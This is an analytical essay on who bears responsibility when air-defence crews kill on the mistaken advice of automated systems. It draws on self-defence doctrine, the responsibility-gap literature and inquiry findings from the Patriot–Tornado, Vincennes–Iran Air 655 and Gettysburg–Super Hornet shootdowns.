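# Responsibility for killing in mistaken self-defence on the advice of an automated system

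## Background: self-defence, automated advice and the kinds of responsibility

An operator at an air-defence battery is watching a radar screen when the computer classifies a moving object as a missile flying straight at the battery. He tries identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic radio exchange by which an aircraft answers that it is friendly, but gets no answer. He has about a minute to decide, and he fires. The object is a friendly aircraft, and both people aboard are killed. A US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado in this way in March 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

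The shot is a case of mistaken self-defence, the use of force by someone who wrongly believes that he or others are under attack. Lawyers and philosophers have written a great deal about such mistakes, as when a householder shoots a harmless caller at the door. The operator's belief had a different source from the householder's. He never saw the aircraft and relied instead on a label, which is the identity a system gives to something it has detected ("missile", "friendly aircraft", "unknown"). Other people had decided long before that night which signals would produce which label. An account of who answers for the deaths therefore has to cover the operator, the officers who trained him and wrote his orders, the engineers and suppliers behind the software, and the state he served.

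### The conditions of self-defence

*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) summarises the doctrine in domestic criminal law as allowing a person to use force that would otherwise be a crime if he reasonably believes he needs it to ward off an imminent and unlawful attack. Moral philosophers use similar conditions, though they tend to speak of an unjust threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls a threat unjust when the person facing it is not liable to it, meaning that he still has his right not to suffer that harm. A guard who holds an armed robber at gunpoint, for example, does not pose an unjust threat to him.

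Necessity means that nothing milder would stop the attack. Even then, proportionality limits how much harm the victim may do. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who can avoid a slap only by killing her assailant with a flamethrower must put up with the slap. The limit is far stricter for harm to bystanders. A victim may do more harm to his attacker than the attacker threatens to do to him, but he may kill an innocent bystander only if doing so achieves a much greater good.

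Scholars disagree most about imminence. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* argues that the law should not require an attack to be imminent, because when force is the only way to stop an attack that is not yet imminent, this requirement forbids the defender his only means of protection. A common reply is that a defender can rarely be sure that force is necessary until the attack is close.

That dispute matters less to the operator, because a missile in flight is about as imminent as a threat can be. It matters more that so much of the argument for firing depends on a single label. If the label "missile" is correct, the attack is under way, no warning will turn it back, and shooting it down kills nobody, because a missile has no crew. Imminence, necessity and proportionality all follow, or nearly so, from that label. If it is wrong, all three fail together, and the operator has killed people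 without believing that he was killing anyone. By contrast, an officer who fires on a track labelled "hostile aircraft" knows that there may be people in it.

### Ships and batteries as defenders

The operator is protecting his unit as well as himself. Militaries around the world assert a right of unit self-defence, and Trumbull (2012) examines its source in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*. The unit can be a platoon, a ship, an aircraft or a task force operating as one. Either a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack) triggers the right. The force used must be necessary and proportionate, and the unit should give a warning first where time allows. Commanders often have to judge all this on incomplete and conflicting information.

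Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a force may fire, including in self-defence. The standing rules of engagement of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, while individual members may defend themselves unless the unit commander directs otherwise. An operator serving under such a commander does not have a private person's freedom to choose whether to shoot, and if the track is a missile and he does nothing, he has failed the people around him.

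Scholars disagree about the legal basis of the right. Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on the law of war, holds that a single unit answering an attack differs only in scale from a whole army doing so, which would make the shot an act of national self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Trumbull objects that this conflates the soldier with the state. He points to the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Under the statute, a person is not criminally liable for acting reasonably and proportionately to defend himself or another against an imminent and unlawful use of force, but taking part in a defensive operation is not in itself a ground for relief. The statute supports Trumbull at least to the extent that a state's claim to have been defending itself does not by itself clear the soldier who fired.

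Trumbull writes mainly about peacetime. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy combatants without waiting to be attacked. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* observes that individual self-defence is largely absent from the law that governs the fighting. So a crew that fires "in self-defence" during a war is using a category from its rules of engagement, and compliance with those rules does not by itself show that the shot was lawful.

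### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The computer at the battery is a decision-support system, which is software that collects, classifies or ranks information for a person who then decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to the Red Cross definition quoted in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024).

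The distinction covers very different arrangements. Holland Michel imagines a drone that alerts its operators to objects of interest, which pilots then fly out to bomb. Nobody would call that drone an autonomous weapon. He then supposes that the drone also plans the attack, and that a human only approves or refuses the plan. A person still decides, but he is judging a plan he did not make, using facts that the software has already filtered. A battery operator who has a label and a minute to decide is in a position more like this approver's than the pilots'.

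### Kinds of responsibility

Arguments about automated systems often shift between different meanings of "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing these meanings. The least demanding is causal responsibility, which means having contributed causally to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. They suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the operator's case, one such set contains the false label, the missing IFF reply, rules that permitted firing, and his decision to fire. If any of these were removed, the rest would not suffice. All of them are therefore causes of the deaths, as is whatever fault silenced the aircraft's radio, though no one would blame the radio.

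Like the radio, software can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues deny that it can bear moral or legal responsibility. Their reasons are that no legal system treats an AI system as a person and that such a system cannot choose to act differently.

Moral responsibility depends on facts about the agent. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a person is responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. The operator appears to meet these conditions, since he knows what a missile does and that friendly aircraft share the sky. His culpability is the degree to which he deserves blame, given what he knew, could have known and could have done. A person may be morally responsible for a death without being culpable for it.

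Legal responsibility can itself be criminal, civil or state responsibility. A person who is criminally responsible can be convicted and punished, usually only on proof of a guilty state of mind or serious carelessness. Civil responsibility obliges a person, company or public body to compensate those who suffered a loss, and ordinary carelessness is often enough to establish it. State responsibility is a state's responsibility for breaking its obligations under international law. A soldier's official acts count as acts of his state, so the state may be responsible for a shot even if no one committed a crime in firing it.

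Porter and colleagues treat causing the outcome as a precondition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. Some philosophers deny that moral responsibility requires it. The encyclopedia discusses a bank robber posted as lookout who falls asleep during a robbery that would have gone ahead without him. He contributes nothing to the danger the gang creates, yet he seems answerable along with the others because he joined them in the robbery. If so, people in a joint enterprise can be morally responsible for outcomes they did not help cause. An air-defence network is also a joint enterprise, though not a criminal one.

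### Justification and excuse

A justification makes an act that is normally wrong permissible in the circumstances. Someone who can survive a murder attempt only by killing the attacker has a justification for doing so. An excuse leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the blame. If a man's friends secretly put alcohol in his drinks and he then, mildly drunk, threatens to assault a stranger, he does wrong but deserves less blame than a sober man would.

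Killings based on a reasonable mistake are hard to classify as either justified or excused. Under the legal formula above, a reasonable belief is enough for a justification, so an operator who reasonably trusted the label has one. Many philosophers would say that he has only an excuse, because the airmen had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and his evidence, however good, could not take that right away. The distinction matters because excusing the operator concedes that his shot wronged the airmen, whereas a justification based on belief alone leaves it unclear whether they have a complaint.

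### The responsibility gap

The conclusion of the best-known argument about machines and responsibility is that sometimes nobody is to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that a person can rightly be held responsible for an outcome only if he had control, meaning that he knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions. With ordinary machines, control passes from maker to user through the operating manual. The maker specifies how the device will behave, and a user who operates it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the maker. In Matthias's example, someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly bears full responsibility, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer does.

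A machine that continues to learn after delivery does not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts its own parameters to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and the building's staff did not order it. Matthias calls such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should answer although no person meets the conditions for blame.

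*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers can defend themselves if they disclosed the system's limits, or if its choices went beyond anything they could predict or control. It is more natural to blame the commander, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

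Both writers considered having a human make the final decision as a remedy. Matthias rejects having an expert check every output of a system for diagnosing lung cancer, because people build such systems for places that have no expert. More generally, he thinks supervision fails when the machine has information that the operator lacks or works too fast for the operator, and his examples include radar-based flight control. Sparrow grants that human approval avoids his dilemma for the time being, but he asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible if the pilot relies on icons that an AI has wrongly marked as friend or foe.

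The pilot is in nearly the same position as the battery operator. Unlike Sparrow's commander, the operator chose the target, so a moral agent made the decision. His difficulty is mainly one of knowledge, because he cannot look at the aircraft and can check very little in a minute. Holland Michel concludes that a human "in the loop" does not assure accountability, since it is unreasonable to hold a user responsible for an error he could not have detected, and the builders may also have acted in good faith. He adds that responsibility for a decision made jointly by human and machine may sometimes be harder to apportion than responsibility for launching a fully autonomous weapon. This is plausible. If a human lookout had shouted "missile", investigators could ask whether the lookout had been careless. When a machine supplies the label, they find many people who each decided some part of how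 it was produced.

The responsibility gap may still be narrower for advisory systems than these arguments suggest. Matthias's argument depends on the machine being able to learn. When a label follows from written criteria, people wrote those criteria and could have written them differently. Sparrow accepts that war will always include some deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He objects to weapons that make such deaths typical, so on his view a single blameless mistake would not be enough to condemn a decision-support system.

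### Three ways for the decision to go wrong

What the operator could have known depends on where the error lay. The system's label may be false, a person may misread correct data, or the unit may act on a picture it has reason to think is incomplete. One incident can combine these errors. In the 2003 shooting, for example, the crew followed a false label on a degraded picture.

A false label is initially the error of someone other than the operator. If no information available to the operator contradicted it, his share of the blame seems small, and the harder questions concern the people who set and tested the criteria. His share may be larger if he had contrary information and followed the label anyway. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated advice when other available information should have led to a different choice. How far a person can resist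 this tendency with only a minute to decide is partly an empirical question.

Misreading occurs when a system's output is correct but a person misunderstands it. For example, the system correctly tracks an aircraft as it climbs, but a crew member reports that it is descending towards the ship. The software has worked correctly in a narrow sense, and the mistake is human. But designers can make such a mistake likely. If a display shows altitude only as a changing number, someone under stress has to work out the trend in his head, and whoever approved the display may share responsibility if he gets it wrong.

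A degraded picture lacks information that would have corrected the crew's first impression, because a data link is down or the unit never received the current IFF codes. Everything on the screen may still be true. Failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence of an enemy in any case, since a friend whose equipment has failed won't answer either. A crew that knows its picture is incomplete has a reason to hesitate that a crew with a complete but false picture lacks, but hesitating is also dangerous if the track might be a missile. The commanders who sent the unit out without its links or codes usually had much longer to consider that decision than the minute or so a crew may have to decide whether to fire.

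## How a system's output becomes a shot: three air-defence engagements

In an air-defence engagement, sensors receive a radar signal, software or an operator labels the object, and a display shows the crew some of this information. Someone then decides, under the rules of engagement and in the time left, whether to fire a missile. A mistake at one stage can go uncorrected through all the later ones.

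Official inquiries have reconstructed three such sequences in detail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard. In 2003 the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a fighter from its own carrier strike group. Each crew believed it was defending itself or the ships around it.

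### The Patriot battery and Tornado ZG710

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up an object coming towards them.

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radar emissions, so a radar crew that detects one has good reason to think itself the target. The criteria in the computer were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent towards the airfield. The Board thought the criteria should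 have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

One of the characteristics behind the label was the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew interrogated the track and got no answer, they were therefore seeing the same evidence again, though it must have looked like confirmation.

The aircraft did not answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but the airmen could not follow them because they did not know theirs had failed. The Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification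 and the engagement.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all Coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board held that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It is hard to judge how much more likely, because if the aircraft's equipment had lost all power, it would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

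A lack of communications may explain why the battery had no codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought that if they had, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

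The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the crew complied with them. The Board criticised the rules as not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. In effect, the rules depended on the system's classification being correct, so a crew could comply with them and still kill two of its allies.

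Patriot crews also learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but the training concentrated on recognising generic threats and did not prepare them for the threats specific to Iraq or for false alarms. People who have practised only with genuine threats have little basis for doubting the system when it labels something a threat.

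The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Board found that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This does not show that the crew should have waited. They could not have known that the label was about to change, and if the object had been a missile, the delay could have killed them. The finding is stronger evidence against combining a doctrine of early engagement with broad criteria, because the doctrine led crews to act on a label before the system had gathered the data that would have corrected it.

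The Board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's autonomous operation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The published route home did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the arcs their missiles could cover.

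US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules, and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British findings are consistent with clearing the crew, but they are harder to reconcile with naming the transponder as the only cause, because the silent aircraft was classified as a missile only under criteria that somebody had written too broadly.

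### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data from each moment with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from two superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

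On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The ship closed in and opened fire on them. About four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield. The cruiser's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, heading almost directly for the ship.

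The airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned airway. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, the mode for civil aircraft, although military aircraft could use it too. The tapes contain only that code for the whole flight. An operator aboard the Vincennes nevertheless reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

Fogarty traced the probable source of this error to a separate IFF device. Its operator manually set the distance from which it accepted replies, and the setting did not follow a moving aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept the same setting for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still set to accept replies from near the airfield while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground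 could have reached the ship. If this is right, the device received a genuine military code and the operator assigned it to the wrong aircraft.

An operator had first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" in Aegis as the aircraft came out over the water from Iran. After the report of the Mode II code, a crew member tagged it "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. Aegis had not made this identification. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. But the rest of the crew saw the tag beside genuine radar data, with nothing to mark it as one operator's conclusion. Crist said that entering "F-14" into the system had formed "a positive, authoritative identification".

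The second major error concerned altitude. The system recorded the aircraft at 11,230 feet when it was 16 nautical miles away, 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles. The missiles struck at 13,500 feet, and the airliner had not descended at any point before that. Yet from about 15 miles the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information about tracks over the ship's internal circuit, reported that it was losing height, and by the end he was shouting. Another operator remembered it at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away and told investigators that he could not get the figure out of his mind.

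Fogarty could not fully explain this. The coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb. He may have called out only the range, which was falling, and others may have taken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who has already decided what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Some of the testimony may also have described the wrong moment. Fogarty found that one supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage was falling into the sea.

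The report went to the captain through his air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him. The adviser's console would have shown him at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not check it. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, normally relied on trained operators to read such consoles. Most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the cruiser was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment from the desks.

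The crew had some evidence that they were tracking an airliner. One person stood and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Two crew members of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, remembered identifying it as an Iranian passenger flight. The frigate's captain judged that it was no threat, but partly because its course would take it past his own ship, a reassurance Rogers did not have.

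Under the rules of engagement, a commander's first responsibility was to defend his ship against attack or the threat of imminent attack. McCarthy (1991) recounts in *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655* that the United States had revised the rules after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, apparently by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The revision stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Vincennes's crew told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that they would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed but ordered a warning first. His approval was not an independent check, because he had no live data link to verify what the crew told him.

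The crew then warned the aircraft repeatedly on the military and civil distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the civil frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. In some, the crew called it an Iranian F-14, so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to think they were meant for him.

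Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals that would help to identify it as a fighter. He decided to fire when it was close to 10 miles away. Just over seven minutes had passed since the first detection, but Fogarty calculated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. According to Crowe, the first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers made the decision.

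Two explanations of the disaster have circulated since. One is that the crew trusted a computer that misled them. Wills, an analyst whom the American Homefront Project (2025) interviewed after the Gettysburg incident, recalled that the people watching the display thought they saw a descending F-14, and concluded that what is on a screen can be deceptive. The other is that the system was right and the crew misread it. Pentagon sources gave reporters this account before the report came out, and Time based the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines* on it.

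The tapes strongly suggest that the crew misread the altitude. The consoles showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the command system for tactical information. Trusting the computer's altitude data over the crew's reports of it would have helped.

The over-trust account better explains why the crew accepted the F-14 label. The tactical information coordinator recalled interrogating the aircraft again after the Mode II report and getting only a Mode III reply, yet he and several others treated the label as settled. They were trusting a colleague's conclusion, though, which had gained authority by appearing on the display. Automation bias concerns a machine's own advice, but the Vincennes case shows that a crew can defer in the same way to an entry one of its own members has made.

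The crew's misreading does not clear the designers either. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone relying on them had to hear it from somebody else. They also drew the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the middle, so he counted it against the aircraft that it was three or four miles from the centre. The changes proposed afterwards also suggest that the fault was not wholly the crew's. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and having the IFF device follow a selected track. Crowe wanted a way of showing whether a contact was rising or falling. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Navy would modify the displays and also subject Aegis operators to psychological testing.

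The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Their opinions alone cannot establish whether the ship would have fired without the errors.

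They disagreed about fault as well. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist accepted that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts before him, but issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe thought the adviser's conduct was not culpable either, and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, had the letter withdrawn, which left nobody aboard formally at fault. Fogarty and Crowe assigned part of the responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into the area of a gun battle, and Crowe called Iran's actions the proximate cause.

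Crowe had a stake in the findings he reviewed. On the day of the shooting he had announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set out how Fogarty's findings contradicted him. But according to McCarthy, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, agreed with the American military that the ship's mistake was reasonable in the circumstances. McCarthy adds that the Vincennes had entered Iran's territorial sea during the gun battle, which bears on the claim of self-defence. Iran rejected the findings and took its case to the International Court of Justice.

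### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, commanding air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As the carrier's aircraft came back to land, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit and survived. The second missile passed about one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

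The Navy released its investigation report, heavily redacted, in December 2025. It is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times. Air Force Times and TWZ both quote from it at length.

The ship's sensors were in poor condition that night. Its IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, had been losing its connection and was down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the crew was changing shifts in the combat information centre, the room from which the ship fights. The article also states that no mechanical failure contributed to the event, which is hard to reconcile with the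 malfunctions it lists.

As a result, the jets appeared on the screens as "unknown". Unlike Patriot's "missile" label, this one was accurate, because the ship had not identified the aircraft. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and, wrongly, that IFF and Link 16 were working. If both beliefs had been true, an unidentified object flying towards the group would very probably have been hostile.

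An example with invented numbers shows how much the second belief mattered. Suppose that a missile never answers IFF and that a friendly aircraft fails to answer one interrogation in a hundred. Silence is a hundred times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If faulty equipment misses one friend in three, silence is only three times as likely from a missile. A crew unaware of the fault would overestimate the strength of this evidence by a factor of more than thirty. According to TWZ, the people on watch did not know that the IFF was down, because the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command.

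The crew had other reasons to be unsure of what they were seeing. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that night's strike. A ten-day exercise for the group to sail together was cut to two days for lack of a refuelling ship, according to The Aviationist. Members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The strike group then reassigned some of the jets to defend the group against the Houthi response. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators this had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

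The rules seem to have mattered less here than they did with the Patriot battery. A Navy officer who briefed reporters said that key crew members had failed to take the proper steps, which would have kept them from firing on friendly jets. The press accounts do not give how long Hodges had to decide, but once the firing began, the ship launched both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

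The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given the "totality of information" available to him. He had low situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent and could have been prevented by action at multiple levels".

Investigators blamed the captain most but found fault throughout the chain of command. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that sailors missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns, and relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and, on the cruiser,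 a lack of "forceful backup", a naval term for subordinates speaking up when they see a superior going wrong.

Responsibility also went beyond the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and crews. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the system. So the captain had taken a defective system into combat. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. It says it has held people accountable, but it has redacted their names and any punishments.

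### What a commander knew and what he could have known

Rogers and Hodges each commanded an Aegis cruiser during a real attack, and each relied on false information from his team when he fired at an aircraft that was not threatening him. Rogers's decision killed 290 people and Hodges's killed nobody, but the Navy found that only Rogers had acted prudently.

Part of the explanation is that the reviewers judged the two decisions against different information. Crowe judged Rogers by what was in his mind at the time, so his subordinates' errors counted in his favour, because he had believed them and had no time to check. The Gettysburg investigators compared the decision with all the information available to the captain. If Crowe had done the same for the Vincennes, he would have had to count the climb shown on the consoles and the civil transponder code against the decision to fire. He might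 still not have condemned Rogers, who had a gun battle to fight and perhaps a minute to decide, but he would have had to explain why the captain could not get information that was a few feet away.

The Gettysburg investigators also held that Hodges could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his crew's weak proficiency before the engagement. The equipment had been failing for weeks, so he had far longer to deal with it than he had to assess the incoming tracks. Rogers could be criticised on similar grounds in the Vincennes case. He had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer who had not completed his qualification in a post meant to provide a second check on the reports. Crist acknowledged the weakness but thought that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen it, given how the team had performed in training.

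Either measure favours the Patriot crew. Nothing on their screen contradicted the label, and they had not chosen the criteria, their training or their equipment, some of which was missing. The factors the Board listed point to decisions that other people made well before that night.

| Engagement | Was the label right? | Did the crew follow it? | Whom did the inquiries fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No. The software classified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. | Yes, within about a minute. | No individual. The RAF Board criticised the criteria, rules, training and procedures, as well as the aircraft's IFF. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew. |
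| Vincennes and Flight 655, 1988 | The recorded altitude and transponder code were right. The "F-14" tag, which a crew member entered, was wrong. | They followed the tag and misreported the altitude. | Nobody aboard in the end. Crist censured one officer, and Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Fogarty and Crowe held Iran partly responsible. |
| Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024 | "Unknown" was accurate as far as it went, but the ship should have been able to identify the jets as friendly. | They went beyond it and took the jets for missiles. | The captain above all, then others up and down the chain of command. The fleet commander admitted a failure of his own. |

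## Counterfactual tests: would the shot have been fired without the system?

General Crist and Admiral Crowe had both read the inquiry into the Vincennes, but they disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had influenced Captain Rogers's decision to fire. Lawyers usually approach such questions with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs.

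To apply the test to a decision-support system, we imagine the engagement without the system and ask whether the crew would still have fired. We can imagine this in several ways, and the answer depends on which we choose.

### Four meanings of "without the system"

Asking what the crew would have done with no system at all is useless for a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser, because the equipment that labels aircraft also finds the target and guides the missile. The crew could not fire without it, so this test would make the system a but-for cause even if it had correctly labelled an aircraft "friendly" and the crew had ignored the label.

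A more useful test keeps the system but changes the label it gave. We can ask whether the shot would have been fired if the system had labelled the aircraft correctly, which isolates the effect of the error. We can also ask whether it would have been fired if the criteria for labelling something a missile had been narrower, which tests the decision of the people who wrote them. Narrower criteria would not necessarily have produced a correct label, because the system might have labelled the aircraft "unknown" instead.

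Finally, we can compare the system with the older one it replaced, to test whether the decision to buy it made a difference to this death. If the older system would have made the same mistake, the purchase made no difference, even though the shot might not have been fired without the false label.

Causal modellers have a precise way of changing only the label. They describe a situation with variables and equations that set each variable's value from the values of others. One equation might set the label from the radar track and the IFF reply, and another might set the crew's decision from the label and their orders. To find out what would have happened under a different label, the modeller deletes the label's equation, sets the label to the chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Everything else stays the same, including the radar track and whether the launcher works.

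The result depends on which variables the modeller included. Halpern points out that a model of a forest fire with no variable for unattended campfires can never identify a campfire as the cause. Modellers also treat some facts as fixed background, much as lawyers treat oxygen as a condition of a fire rather than a cause. If an inquiry treats the software's criteria as background, it can find causes only among the crew. Halpern thinks disputes about causes are often disputes about the model, and he offers no formal method for settling them.

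### The comparisons applied to the three engagements

If the Patriot crew's screen had shown a friendly aircraft, they would almost certainly not have fired, since they were acting under rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. The false missile label was therefore a but-for cause of the deaths. It is less certain that narrower classification criteria would have prevented the shot. The RAF Board wanted criteria based on the known Iraqi threat, but whether these would have excluded a Tornado descending towards Kuwait depends on how Iraq's missiles flew. If the narrower criteria had led the system to label the Tornado "unknown", the crew would have lacked their specific ground for firing and would probably have held back. The Board did not compare the Patriot with an older system.

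The Board's counterfactual claims vary in strength. It found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, which is a but-for finding. It also found that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, which leaves open whether the crew would have fired even with them. Because the Board lists both as contributory factors, we cannot assume that every factor on the list is a but-for cause.

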